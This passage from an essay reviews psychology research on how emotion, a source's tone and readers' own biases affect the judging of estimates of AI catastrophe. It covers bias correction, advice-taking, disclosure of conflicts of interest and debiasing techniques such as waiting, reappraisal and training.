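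Some of the changes were probably noise, since all five judges agreed on at most 16% of the comparisons in any set. The study also combined all emotions, so its results don't show the effect of fear alone, and it measured how convincing people found an argument rather than what probability they took from it. Still, it shows that a language model can do much of step 3. Models were much worse at predicting how emotion would affect people's judgements of particular arguments. The 11 that Chen and Eger tested did little or no better than guessing.

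Other experiments have tested whether emotion makes people reason less logically. Most use statements of the form "if p, then q". For example, it is invalid to argue, "If a model is dangerous, its makers will delay it. They have delayed it, so it is dangerous", because they may have delayed it for another reason. In *Reasoning About Emotional and Neutral Materials* (2004), Isabelle Blanchette and Anne Richards found that people drew more invalid conclusions from emotional statements than from neutral ones. The same happened with neutral words that the researchers had given emotional associations through conditioning, so differences in the words' meaning can't explain it.

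Jung, Wranke and colleagues (2014), in *How emotions affect logical reasoning*, tried to separate the effects of the reasoner's mood and the problem's content. In one experiment, 30 students took an intelligence test and received false feedback before solving logic problems. Those told they had done about average got 31% of the problems wrong, compared with 40% for those told they had done well and 45% for those told they had done badly. Only the group told they had done badly was clearly worse than the average group. Content had a different effect, as students made the fewest errors on problems about negative events (36%) and the most on problems about positive ones (42%).

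In another of their experiments, nine people with a spider phobia made errors on 43% of problems about spiders and 37% of neutral ones, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. In another, 34 students made more errors on problems about exams than on neutral ones (45% against 38%), but those who feared exams did no worse on the exam problems than the other students.

Strong emotion has sometimes accompanied better reasoning. Blanchette, Richards and colleagues (2007), in *Reasoning about emotional contents following shocking terrorist attacks*, tested people in London, Manchester and London, Ontario within a week of the July 2005 London bombings and again six months later. People generally reasoned best about neutral subjects. But people in the attacked city gave more valid answers about terrorism than the others and relied less on their prior beliefs, despite reporting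 stronger emotions. They may have paid closer attention because the subject mattered to them, and people frightened by AI might do the same.

Tone alone can improve reasoning too. In *Syllogisms delivered in an angry voice lead to improved performance*, 17 people listened to logical arguments about neutral subjects and judged 64.4% correctly in a neutral voice, 66.1% in a sad one and 72.6% in an angry one. Metaphors like "gambling" don't reliably damage reasoning, according to *The Double Framing Effect of Emotive Metaphors in Argumentation*.

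Many of these samples are tiny and the results are mixed, so they don't show that readers reason better just because an argument is in neutral words. Restatement is useful mainly because the reader has to write down the steps and can then check them.

### AI disagreements as chains of reasoning

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, did something similar on a much larger scale, using language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026. Two models independently summarised each guest's views and extracted conclusions and premises, and a third compared their work and made the final decision. The models labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a value judgement or a definition.

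This produced 1,943 conclusions, typically with about five premises each. At least one premise was unstated in 76% of cases, so step 2 of the procedure usually takes more than copying out what someone said.

On existential risk, the researchers compared 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones. In 82% of the 9,182 pairs they evaluated, the conclusions contradicted each other. They then looked for the root disagreements, meaning those that didn't follow from another disagreement in the same pair:

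| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Optimists and pessimists differ in more than tone. Even when someone reduces their arguments to premises, they disagree about what AI will do and why. Temperament could still influence which forecasts a person finds plausible, and Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why speakers argue as they do.

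Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted chains and accepted 196 without reservation. But they compared the chains with summaries the models had written, so they could have missed anything the summaries left out. Podcast guests are also an unusual sample of people with views on AI.

The study's comparison of LeCun and Yampolskiy shows why a reader shouldn't always multiply the probabilities of all the premises. Yampolskiy makes a single argument with many parts, while LeCun gives three separate arguments for his conclusion. If each of LeCun's arguments had an independent 50% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one was sound would be 87.5%. Multiplying the three probabilities would give 12.5%, the chance that all three were sound, and would penalise him for offering extra reasons.

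### Where restatement fails

Calm wording can hide a bad argument. "Current safeguards have performed well and should scale to future systems" contains no emotive words, so step 3 doesn't change it. But the argument depends on "should scale", which assumes that what works on today's models will work on much more capable ones. Readers who look for gaps only in texts that use fearful language will miss those in calmly worded ones.

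Restatement can also remove information. "AI may have severe adverse effects on the population" is calmer than "AI may kill everyone", but it leaves out the possibility that everyone dies. Risbey judged climate researchers' use of words like "catastrophic" to be reasonable, and replacing those words with "significant" would have been less accurate. A good test is whether someone who read only the restatement could tell how many people the source expects to die. Replacing an untroubled source's "trivial" can also lose information, because the word may accurately describe a very small risk.

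An argument can be valid without supporting the probability attached to it. In Koçak and colleagues' reconstruction, Yampolskiy argues that nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence, because no complex software stays free of bugs forever and a single fatal mistake allows no second chance. All of this could be true and his estimate of 99.99% could still be wrong, because the probability depends on the time span. If the chance of a fatal failure is 1% a year, the total is less than 10% after ten years and reaches 99.99% only after about 916 years. LeCun's argument has a similar gap. It rests partly on the claims that people have always developed countermeasures to new technology and that advances in AI spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. These are reasons to think the risk is manageable, but they don't show that it is much smaller than the risk of nuclear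 war.

A source may also have evidence that they can't publish, such as tests of an unreleased model. If the public argument supports 3% and the source says 10%, the difference could come from that evidence as well as from fear. The reader can ask for the source's probability at each step of the argument without asking for secrets. An engineer who differs from the reader mainly on how models behave in tests may well know something the reader doesn't, but probably has no such advantage if they differ mainly on whether governments will react in time.

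## Do readers correct too much or too little for an emotional source?

Even after restating an argument carefully, a reader will usually have to take part of the estimate on trust, and may want to raise or lower it to correct for the source's mood. Nobody has measured how well people do this with estimates of AI catastrophe. In experiments with other speakers, people corrected too much for speakers they disliked and too little for advisers who stood to gain from misleading them.

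### How people correct for a bias

Petty, Wegener and White (1998), in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, tested the flexible correction model, which holds that people correct a judgement only if they look for possible biases, find one, have a belief about its direction and size, and are willing and able to adjust for it. They therefore correct for the bias they believe in, which may differ from the real one. If they overestimate a bias, they will overcorrect, and if they correct for a bias that isn't there, they will introduce one.

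Suppose fear has raised a source's odds by 20%, moving the estimate from 8.5% to 10%. A reader who believes that fear doubles people's odds will halve the source's odds and arrive at 5.3%. In log-odds, 5.3% is almost three times as far from 8.5% as 10% is.

People also have to notice a possible bias before they can correct for it, and distress is easier to notice than calm. Readers have an obvious reason to suspect bias when a researcher is in tears, but nothing stands out about a relaxed interview with an engineer. So a reader who believed that fear and complacency distort estimates equally might still correct for fear more often.

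People who know about a bias don't always correct for it by the right amount. In 1994 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke reviewed experiments that warned people about a biasing influence, and reported that some warnings eliminated the bias, some led people to correct too little or too much, and some had no effect (quoted in Econlib, 2010). For example, people who have just been thinking about kindness tend to rate a stranger as kinder than usual, but those who realise that something arbitrary prompted these thoughts tend to rate the stranger as less kind than usual. Psychologists have since had trouble repeating many experiments of this type, so the example is weaker evidence than it once seemed.

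Econlib says economists might treat a mix of overcorrection and undercorrection as a sign of rationality, presumably because errors in both directions can cancel out. But the errors won't cancel if people overcorrect for sources they disagree with and undercorrect for sources they agree with.

### Overcorrecting for a disliked speaker

Petty and colleagues asked 120 students at Ohio State University to read an interview with a speaker and then his speech in favour of making students pass a general exam to graduate. The speaker had previously worked at the University of Michigan, a rival. In one version of the interview he praised Ohio State's students, and in the other he called them less mature than Michigan's. Before giving their opinion of the exam, half the students read a request not to let their view of the speaker influence them.

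Without that request, students who had read the insulting interview liked the proposal less than those who had read the flattering one, scoring −0.35 compared with 0.18 on a standardised scale. With the request, students who had read the insulting interview liked the proposal slightly more, scoring 0.23 compared with −0.07. Only the change for the disliked speaker was statistically significant.

Some versions of the speech contained strong arguments and others weak ones, and the strong ones persuaded students more. Asking students to be unbiased did not change the size of that difference. Students who tried to remove a bias were therefore no better at telling good arguments from bad ones, and a reader who carefully discounts a frightened source may be no better at it either.

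A second experiment, with 56 students, showed how someone can correct for a bias that isn't there. Some students heard that the exam was ten years away and had to keep a seven-digit number in mind, which discouraged them from thinking hard about the speech. Their liking for the speaker strongly affected their ratings, which averaged 12.1 for the flatterer's proposal and 6.0 for the insulter's on a scale from −16 to +16. Others heard that the exam might start the next year and had only one digit to remember. They thought about the arguments, and the speaker's manner hardly affected their ratings (9.0 against 8.4). When the researchers asked some of these students to ignore the speaker, they still corrected for the speaker's manner, and the insulting speaker became more persuasive than the flattering one. The groups averaged only seven students each, but the result matches the theory.

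A reader who has already worked through a frightened researcher's argument step by step is in much the same position as the second group. The researcher's fear may no longer be affecting the reader's conclusion. If so, lowering the estimate to correct for that fear would add an error.

Some students didn't correct at all. Midway through the second experiment, Michigan's football team beat a previously undefeated Ohio State, so Petty and colleagues analysed the students tested after the match separately. These students reported making less effort to ignore their feelings about the speaker (4.9 out of 11, compared with 7.5 before the match), and asking them to be unbiased had no effect. A reader who despises "doomers" or AI executives may be just as unwilling to correct.

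The students were trying to correct their own bias, which came from how they felt about the speaker. A reader who discounts an estimate because its source is afraid is trying to correct the source's bias, and the two corrections can point in opposite directions. Suppose a researcher's panicked posts irritate a reader, who then takes the researcher's 50% estimate less seriously. Correcting for the irritation would give the estimate more weight, while correcting for the researcher's fear would lower it. A reader who corrects only for the fear may discount the estimate twice because of the same posts.

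### Undercorrecting for a biased adviser

People seem to correct too little when the bias comes from an adviser's financial interests. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether it helps to tell people about those interests. They asked 147 students to play a game with six jars of coins worth $18.16 on average. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested a value. Estimators saw the jar from about a metre away for ten seconds, read an adviser's suggestion and made an estimate, earning more the closer they came. Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate, but others earned more when it was too high. The dissertation that Cain wrote under the same title gives these averages:

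| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high estimates, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Estimators who knew about the conflict of interest discounted the advice, but not enough. Their advisers' suggestions were $7.68 higher than those of advisers who gained from accuracy, and their own estimates were $3.93 higher, so they removed only about half of the exaggeration. Their average estimate was almost exactly right, but only by luck, because people with no reason to exaggerate tended to undervalue the jars. Individually, they made larger errors than estimators who didn't know about the conflict.

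Disclosure also changed the advice, because advisers exaggerated more when they knew that the estimator had been warned. Cain suggests that some expected a discount and raised their figures to compensate, while others felt entitled to exaggerate because the estimator had been warned. Similarly, if frightened AI researchers know that people mark down their numbers for fear, some may inflate them, and AI executives who expect people to distrust their optimism may sound more confident than they are. There is no direct evidence that either group does this.

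A second experiment, in which 261 people estimated house prices, gave similar results for advisers. Those who gained from accuracy suggested about $204,000 on average. Those who gained from high estimates suggested $236,000 when this incentive was secret and $255,000 when they had to disclose it. A later replication with house prices also found that disclosure made advisers exaggerate more, but found little or no sign that it changed how far people discounted the advice or how accurate their own estimates were. But when the replication's data were combined with the original study's, people who received disclosures earned less. In some other settings, disclosure has made advisers less biased. The evidence that people fail to correct enough is therefore weaker than the evidence that advisers exaggerate.

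One reason readers correct too little is anchoring, the tendency to shift an estimate towards any number one has just seen. In an experiment by Cain and Moore, 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some also read a warning that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The suggestions strongly affected their answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. A reader who dismisses Yampolskiy's 99.99% as despair may still give a higher estimate than if they had never seen it. The engineer's 0.1% could lower an estimate in the same way.

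Professional experience may not help much. *Conflict of Interest Disclosures Don't Alter the Recommendations of Peer Reviewers* (Maderer, 2019) reports that telling peer reviewers about researchers' conflicts of interest, as many journals require, had no effect on the reviewers' recommendations or on their ratings of a paper's methods and objectivity. *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (Rose, Sah and colleagues, 2021) reports that letters about doctors' links with companies informed patients but did not reliably make them allow for bias.

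Cain and Banker (2020) argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear the adviser is lying. Outside the laboratory, bias is often unintentional. Cain thinks people underestimate it because they imagine deliberate corruption, and a person who trusts an adviser's honesty sees nothing to correct. Emotional bias is unintentional too, so a reader who is sure a researcher or engineer is sincere may correct too little for it.

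Distrust doesn't always reduce an adviser's influence in face-to-face conversations. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The burden of disclosure*, found that people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest could trust the advice less but feel more pressure to follow it, because they felt obliged to help the adviser. People might feel similar pressure to agree with a friend who admits to being terrified of AI, but they would not feel it when reading a stranger's post.

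### Do scientists lose credibility when they show emotion?

Climate scientists have faced this problem for years. Many of them told a Guardian survey how frightened they were about future temperatures, and other scientists ridiculed some of them for it, according to Islands Business' *'We have emotions too'*. The surveyed scientists replied that acknowledging strong emotions was vital to their work.

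The public seems to be more forgiving. In a survey experiment with 2,046 people, *Emotional researchers or emotional audiences?* (2023) compared reactions to climate researchers described as angry, sad or neither. People trusted information from the angry researchers slightly less, but trusted the sad ones about as much as the unemotional ones. The effect of anger didn't reappear in a second study of 1,219 people. *Narratives of hope and concern?* (van Eck and van der Meer, 2025) likewise found, in a study of 882 Americans, that climate scientists didn't lose significant credibility by expressing feelings or telling personal stories, and could gain credibility if the emotion matched the story.

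Hostility damages a source's credibility more than sadness does. *Hot topics in science communication* (König and Jucks, 2019) found that aggressive language in a scientific debate made a speaker seem less trustworthy and the information less credible. People may also doubt that an emotion is real. *Emotions on Our Screens* (Andrews, Olson and Krupnikov, 2026) found in six preregistered experiments on climate change that people considered emotional posts and quotes less authentic and less appropriate than more neutral ones.

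Calling someone emotional can make their argument seem weaker. In one experiment, 86 people read about a disagreement in which someone told either a woman or a man to "calm down". They considered the woman's argument less legitimate than the man's. A second written experiment, with 126 people, gave the same result, but a third, in which 251 people watched the disagreement on video, did not. A British experiment with 1,676 people found that emotional speeches made politicians seem less competent, but the effect was no larger for women than for men. The evidence that women are judged more harshly is therefore mixed. Still, the effect appeared in both written experiments, and most people read catastrophe estimates rather than hear them, so a journalist who calls a researcher "distraught" may lower readers' opinion of an argument without answering it.

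In *Emotional researchers or emotional audiences?*, the audience's own feelings had the largest effects. People who felt more anger or sadness about the climate took the researcher more seriously and trusted the information more. Those who felt no sadness trusted a sad researcher less than an unemotional one, and those with low to moderate anger trusted an angry researcher less than an unemotional one. The study didn't induce these feelings, so they may reflect what people already believed about climate change. But we would expect this pattern if people penalise emotion mainly when they don't share it.

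### When a calm warning seems insincere

Readers may also distrust a source for sounding too calm about a high estimate. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, assumes that AI safety researchers sincerely believe their warnings and attributes their trouble convincing others to their tone. He compares the tone of Hubinger's post about human extinction to that of an announcement that many Anthropic employees like the card game *Magic: the Gathering*.

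Wennerberg also cites the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who wrote that there was a "maybe 20%" chance that AI misalignment would stop people living normally within a year, through death, enslavement or wider damage such as a major war. Wennerberg thinks the post's length and careful qualifications obscured its message. He writes that if he believed extinction was that likely, he would be out of his mind and "wouldn't be making pretty charts about it". By contrast, members of the protest group Stop AI have chained themselves to the gates of OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody doubts that they believe what they say, but Wennerberg says they seem to have been driven "a little bit mad".

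Wennerberg explains the calm by saying that safety researchers take the danger seriously and believe this requires a cool head. His essay is one person's reaction, and he doesn't try to judge whether the predictions are true. But van Eck and van der Meer's finding that emotion should match the story gives some support to his view that a cheerful or clinical tone makes an extinction warning harder to believe.

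Readers who react in these ways doubt a worried source's judgement if the source sounds distressed and their sincerity if they sound calm. A source who isn't worried can also face doubt either way. An engineer who laughs at the idea of extinction may seem complacent, and one who argues angrily against it may seem to be protecting a career.

It can be reasonable to trust a source less for being distressed, or less for being calm, but not both. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that a source's estimate is reliable, and that the source is equally likely to be distressed or calm. If distress would lower that figure to 50%, calm must raise it to 70%, because the two possibilities have to average 60%. A reader who would drop to 50% either way should have started at 50%. That reader already distrusted the source and is using the source's manner to justify it.

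### Seeing bias on the other side

The psychologist Emily Pronin and her colleagues called people's tendency to see bias more easily in others than in themselves the "bias blind spot." Pronin argues that people look for their own biases by introspection and usually find none, because biases mostly work without awareness, but judge others by what they say and do. Someone who reaches a different conclusion from the same facts therefore looks biased to a reader who sees only a wish to be accurate in their own motives.

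In the Ohio State experiment, introspection revealed little about bias. Even students who weren't asked to be unbiased said they had tried to ignore their feelings about the speaker, rating their effort at 6.9 out of 11 on average. Yet those feelings made a six-point difference among the distracted students. Trust can also hide bias. Cain cites research in which many people accepted that conflicts of interest could affect doctors in general, but few could imagine them affecting their own doctor.

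People also give less weight to opinions that are far from their own. In *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, Yaniv and Milyavsky asked 170 students to guess the dates of 24 historical events. The students then saw two, four or eight other students' guesses and could revise their own, with a bonus for accuracy. They kept their first answer almost 40% of the time, although fewer than 5% of first answers were correct. When they saw four or eight other guesses, their revisions best matched a rule of dropping the one or two guesses furthest from their own and averaging the rest.

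The advice still reduced participants' average error by 27% to 33%, but they would have done better by taking the median of all the guesses, including their own. With four or eight other guesses, dropping those furthest from the group's consensus also worked better than dropping those furthest from their own guess, as participants did.

The same habit could move two readers' estimates of AI catastrophe further apart. Suppose one reader starts at 1% and another at 40%, and both hear the frightened researcher's 50% and the relaxed engineer's 0.1%. The table shows each reader's final estimate if they average their own with both of the others in log-odds, and if they first drop whichever of the two is further from their own.

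| Reader's starting estimate | Average of all three | Source dropped | Average of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.1% | Frightened researcher | 0.3% |
| 40% | 8.0% | Relaxed engineer | 45% |

If the readers use all three estimates, they move much closer together. If each drops the estimate furthest from their own, they finish further apart than they began, even though they heard the same two people. The first can plausibly say they dropped the researcher's estimate because the researcher was panicking, and the second that they dropped the engineer's because the engineer was in denial. Each has noticed a real emotion, but only in the source they already disagreed with, and the bias blind spot makes it hard for either to see this.

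Real readers are probably less extreme. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six experiments in which people gave less weight to both very distant and very close advice, although the total change in their estimates kept growing with distance. Close advice often left the estimate unchanged but made people more confident in it. The reader at 40% who hears the researcher's 50% might therefore barely change their estimate but become more confident in it.

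A reader who isn't sure how reliable a source is can sensibly give less weight to an estimate far from their own, because a very surprising number can be a sign that the source is unreliable. That reason applies equally to a calm source who gives the same number. If a reader at 1% gives the researcher's 50% little weight because it seems implausible, and then subtracts more because the researcher is frightened, the reader needs separate evidence that fear raised the number. A reader whose only sign of bias is that the number seems too high is counting the same disagreement twice.

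## Which techniques reduce the influence of emotion on judgement?

People who try to correct for emotion by willpower often fail, sometimes badly. Lerner, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Emotions and Decision Making*, reviewed 35 years of research, including studies of what might work better. Some techniques weaken the emotion, for example by letting time pass. Others try to keep it out of the decision, for example by changing how the choice is set up. The reviewers thought techniques needing little effort were the most promising, because busy people rarely keep up the others.

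Most of this research concerns incidental emotion, which comes from something unrelated to the judgement, such as anger from a quarrel with a neighbour shortly before estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe. Integral emotion comes from the subject itself, such as fear after finding an argument for catastrophe convincing. Removing the anger should help, since the quarrel has no bearing on AI risk. A technique that removes the fear might remove a bias, but it might also remove a sensible response to evidence.

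Integral emotion can still distort how people handle probabilities. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2016), in *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, describe research in which people reacted strongly to a small chance of a highly emotional event, but not much more strongly when the chance grew. Someone who dreads extinction may therefore feel much the same about a 1% risk and a 10% risk, in which case they can't use the strength of their dread to choose between the two estimates.

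### Waiting

The simplest technique is to wait for the emotion to fade, which it does quickly at first and then slowly. In *When Anger Motivates*, an experiment with 34 people, an upsetting film raised average anger from 1.16 to 3.49 (the highest rating anyone gave was 7). The average was 2.03 five minutes later and 2.25 after 25 minutes, when almost half of the original rise remained. At half an hour, people were still angrier than after a neutral film.

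Several studies have tested the effect of waiting with the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leaves both with nothing, so anyone who rejects an offer in anger gives up money. Grimm and Mengel (2010), in *Let me sleep on it*, found that making people wait before answering greatly increased acceptance of low offers. Schmitz, Roider and Oechssler tried a 24-hour cooling-off period in a large internet experiment. It reduced rejections when people were dividing lottery tickets for big prizes, but not when they were dividing cash.

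Neither result shows that waiting makes people more accurate. Accepting a stingy offer earns more money, but rejecting it isn't an error for someone who would rather punish stinginess than take the money.

Lerner and colleagues point out that people seldom wait for an emotion to fade, because many emotions exist to make them act at once. Several US states legally require people to wait before buying a gun, and some require couples to wait a few days between getting a licence and marrying. Readers rarely have a deadline for judging an estimate of AI catastrophe, so someone who has just seen a harrowing post can easily wait until the next day, though this won't help much if they have been frightened of AI for a year.

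### Suppressing a feeling or reinterpreting the situation

People who don't want to wait can try to change what they feel. *Dealing with feeling* (Webb, Miles and Sheeran, 2012) combined 306 experimental comparisons of ways to do this. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations. A positive number means the technique changed the emotion in the intended direction.

| What people did | Effect on emotion |
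|---|---|
| Took a different perspective | 0.45 |
| Reinterpreted the situation | 0.36 |
| Hid the outward signs of the emotion | 0.32 |
| Distracted themselves | 0.27 |
| Reinterpreted their own emotional response | 0.23 |
| Tried not to feel the emotion | −0.04 |
| Tried not to think about what caused it | −0.12 |

Telling oneself to stop being afraid therefore doesn't help on average. Hiding the fear scored better in the analysis, which counted behaviour as well as reported feelings, so a person who kept a straight face would score as less emotional on behaviour. According to Lerner and colleagues, hiding an emotion does little to change what people feel and worsens their memory for the details of what upset them. Someone who concentrates on looking unmoved during a frightened researcher's talk may remember less of the argument.

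Reappraisal means reinterpreting a situation to change how it feels. A student with a bad grade might think "it's just a test". When the subject is AI risk, many soothing reinterpretations assume an answer to the question being judged. A reader who calms down by thinking "this will probably never happen" has lowered the estimate without looking at any evidence. It would be safer to change perspective, perhaps by imagining being an insurer who loses money by pricing the risk too high or too low.

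*A multi-country test of brief reappraisal interventions on emotions* (Wang et al., 2021) reports the largest test of reappraisal, conducted during the COVID-19 pandemic. Researchers randomly assigned 21,644 people in 87 countries and regions to one of two short reappraisal exercises or one of two control groups. Both exercises reduced negative emotions and increased positive ones, but neither made people less willing to take precautions against the virus.

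Another study in the same project shifted feelings in the opposite direction. According to *The Psychological Science Accelerator's COVID-19 rapid-response dataset*, messages about what people stood to lose made them more anxious than messages about what they stood to gain. But people's intentions, views on government policies and efforts to find more information did not differ meaningfully. So feelings about a real danger can change in either direction while people's plans stay the same. Probability estimates may also stay the same, in which case calming down will make a reader feel better without changing their estimate.

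Reappraisal can also change choices without removing any bias. In *The effect of emotion regulation on risk-taking and decision-related activity*, Morawetz, Mohr and colleagues (2019) ran the same task with two groups, of 22 and 29 people. On each trial, participants saw a photograph, often an unpleasant one, and either simply looked at it or tried to view it as a detached observer. They then chose between an investment with a fixed 5% return and a riskier one.

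Detachment improved people's feelings by more than one standard deviation. It also made them choose the safe investment slightly more often, by 0.24 standard deviations in the first group and 0.16 in the second. But simply looking at unpleasant photographs hadn't changed people's choices, so there was no emotional bias for detachment to remove. The safer choices weren't better, either. The risky investments had expected returns of 5% to 11%, so avoiding them often lowered people's expected earnings. Several earlier studies that Morawetz and colleagues cite found the opposite effect, that reappraisal made people take more risks.

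*Can Emotion Regulation Change Political Attitudes in Intractable Conflicts?* reports the longest-lasting effect, in a small study of 60 Jewish Israelis. Half of them learned reappraisal shortly before a Palestinian bid for recognition at the United Nations. Over the next week they got three text messages reminding them to use it, according to PsyPost's *Reappraisal defuses strong emotional responses to Israel-Palestine conflict*. A week after the training, they felt less negative towards Palestinians and more supportive of conciliatory policies than the other half did. The difference in policy views remained five months later. But there is no correct level of support for a policy, so the study can't show whether reappraisal improved anyone's judgement.

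*Estimation Strategy Utilization Is Modulated by Implicit Emotion Regulation* describes an experiment that did measure accuracy. People performed an estimation task after seeing happy, fearful or neutral faces, while using reappraisal, hiding their feelings or just looking. Their accuracy was the same in all three cases, and only their speed changed.

Lerner and colleagues also discuss cancelling one emotion with another. Sadness makes people accept less money to have it now, while gratitude makes them more patient. A frightened reader could watch a comedy before making an estimate. That would add a second bias in the hope of cancelling the first, but nobody knows how much comedy offsets a given amount of fear.

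### Naming the cause of a feeling

People often treat a mood as a reaction to whatever they are judging. In a 1983 study, Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore asked people how satisfied they were with their lives. The weather affected their answers unless the researchers first drew attention to it. The study is less convincing now, because in 2013 Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless found no reliable link between daily weather and life satisfaction among more than a million Americans.

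Other experiments have had mixed results. Västfjäll and colleagues describe one in which people who put a specific name to their emotion stopped using it to judge how well their lives were going. In another, which is closer to estimating the risk of catastrophe, sadness and anger biased people's estimates of how likely sad and infuriating events were. The bias reversed among people who thought harder about their answers, apparently because they overcorrected.

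Identifying the cause of an emotion sometimes does not reduce its influence. Lerner and colleagues report that people who felt disgusted for an unrelated reason still got rid of their possessions, even after a direct warning that disgust could have this effect. Västfjäll and colleagues report that chronically anxious people kept relying on their mood even when its real source was obvious, so the technique may fail for some of the people who most need it.

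Identifying the cause of a feeling also works only for incidental emotion, which comes from something unrelated to the judgement. People who notice that they have slept badly have good reason to distrust a sudden feeling of doom, but if an argument about AI frightened them, knowing this doesn't tell them whether the argument is right.

### Explaining one's reasoning to someone else

Accountability is one of the best-supported techniques. In a 1998 experiment that Lerner and colleagues describe, people who were angry for an unrelated reason decided how severely to punish someone. Their anger affected the punishment less when they expected to justify their decisions to an expert audience. They were just as angry as the others but paid more attention to the relevant facts. This improved how they reached a judgement, but the experiment doesn't quite test accuracy, because there is no correct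 punishment to compare theirs with.

Accountability can also backfire. Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015) warn in *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* that it can lead people to build a better defence of a decision instead of making a better decision. The audience probably matters too. People have a reason to give a higher estimate if they must explain it to worried friends, and a lower one if they must explain it to colleagues at an AI company.

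Financial stakes don't seem to reduce the influence of emotion. Incidental emotions routinely affect decisions with real payoffs, and *The influence of incidental emotions on decision making* (2022), a meta-analysis, found that financial consequences didn't change the size of the effect. Knowing a lot about the subject doesn't protect people much either. Americans followed news about terrorism closely after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but emotions that researchers induced shortly afterwards still shaped how much risk they saw in the world.

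### Fixed rules, defaults and checklists

Setting a rule in advance leaves people less to decide while they are upset. Kirk and colleagues (2011) tested simple rules of this kind in *Self-Regulation in Ultimatum Bargaining*. In their first experiment, people whose goal was to stay calm accepted more unfair offers than people without that goal. In the second, the offers were harder to accept, and people did better if they also had an if–then plan, which links a specific situation to a specific response. A reader of AI news might plan, "If a post makes my heart race, I'll write down its claims before I change my estimate."

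Lerner and colleagues are most hopeful about choice architecture, arranging a choice so that the easy option is a good one. For example, more people save for retirement when their employer enrols them automatically. A good default should matter most when emotion makes people think less carefully. But they admit that most of these arrangements don't account for emotion, so their confidence is based largely on how well defaults work for other problems.

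Aczel and colleagues say that checklists and quantitative models have repeatedly reduced human error. They also describe two habits. One is to ask, before settling on an answer, how one would know if it were wrong. This reduces overconfidence and the influence of numbers one has just seen, though people who list too many reasons against their view can become biased the other way. The other is to assume that one's first estimate was wrong, make a second and average the two. If the two fall on opposite sides of the true value, the average will usually be closer to it than either estimate.

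### Does training in better judgement help?

Training courses could improve judgement for longer, but they have mostly targeted errors that have little to do with emotion. Aczel and colleagues gave 100 Hungarian students a three-hour course on ten biases and compared them with 54 students who had no training. The trained students heard explanations and examples of each bias. For some biases, they also compared different stories to work out what the errors had in common, recalled times when they had made the same error and planned how to avoid it.

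Four weeks later the researchers tested nine of the biases. The students had improved only on a group of four statistical errors, such as trusting small samples too much, and only the more active form of training beat no training. They did not improve significantly on overconfidence or anchoring, where improvement would be most useful to someone reading other people's catastrophe estimates. The test had one question for each bias, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Even so, 46% of the trained students said they had made some everyday decisions differently because of the course, which suggests that people's own reports aren't a good guide to whether such training works.

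Other courses have done better. Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, had people play a computer game or watch a video about six biases, including anchoring and the bias blind spot. The game reduced the biases by about a third or more immediately, and by nearly a quarter or more two months later. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested whether the game helped people who didn't know that anyone was measuring its effect. Either before or after playing, 290 graduate students solved a business case based on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Those who had already played were less likely to choose the worse option, the one that fitted their initial hypothesis. The students' timetables determined the order, so the evidence is slightly weaker than if it had been assigned at random.

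The best evidence that training improves forecasts comes from the four-year geopolitical tournament that also produced the superforecasters. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) reported in *Developing expert political judgment* that forecasters given less than an hour of training had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than those of untrained forecasters in each of the four years. The training taught them to look for comparison classes, average several estimates and watch for common biases.

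None of these courses aimed to teach people to handle fear or complacency. They could still help indirectly, because mood has less influence on an estimate that starts from a comparison class. But AI catastrophe has no agreed comparison class, so the tournament's most useful lesson is harder to apply here.

### The reader's own mood

Readers' own moods may also affect whom they believe. *Blinded by Anger or Feeling the Love* (2008) reports two experiments in which people felt grateful, angry or neutral for reasons unrelated to the task. Grateful people trusted advice most and angry people trusted it least. Grateful people were also the most accurate, because using the advice improved their answers. If the advice had been bad, they would presumably have been the least accurate.

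*Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern* (2012) reports eight experiments on anxiety. Anxious people looked for more advice and relied on it more, apparently because they were less confident in themselves. They also failed to tell good advice from bad, or an adviser with a conflict of interest from one without. If this is right, anxious readers would be drawn to other people's estimates of AI catastrophe but bad at choosing among them, so a reassuring executive could sway them as easily as a frightened researcher.

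The findings on advice may not be right. Francesca Gino, a former Harvard Business School professor, co-wrote both papers behind them. After outside researchers reported signs of altered data in her work, a Harvard investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in four papers, and the university revoked her tenure in 2025. Gino has denied falsifying data. The papers on advice weren't among the four, but their results need independent replication before anyone bases a rule on them.

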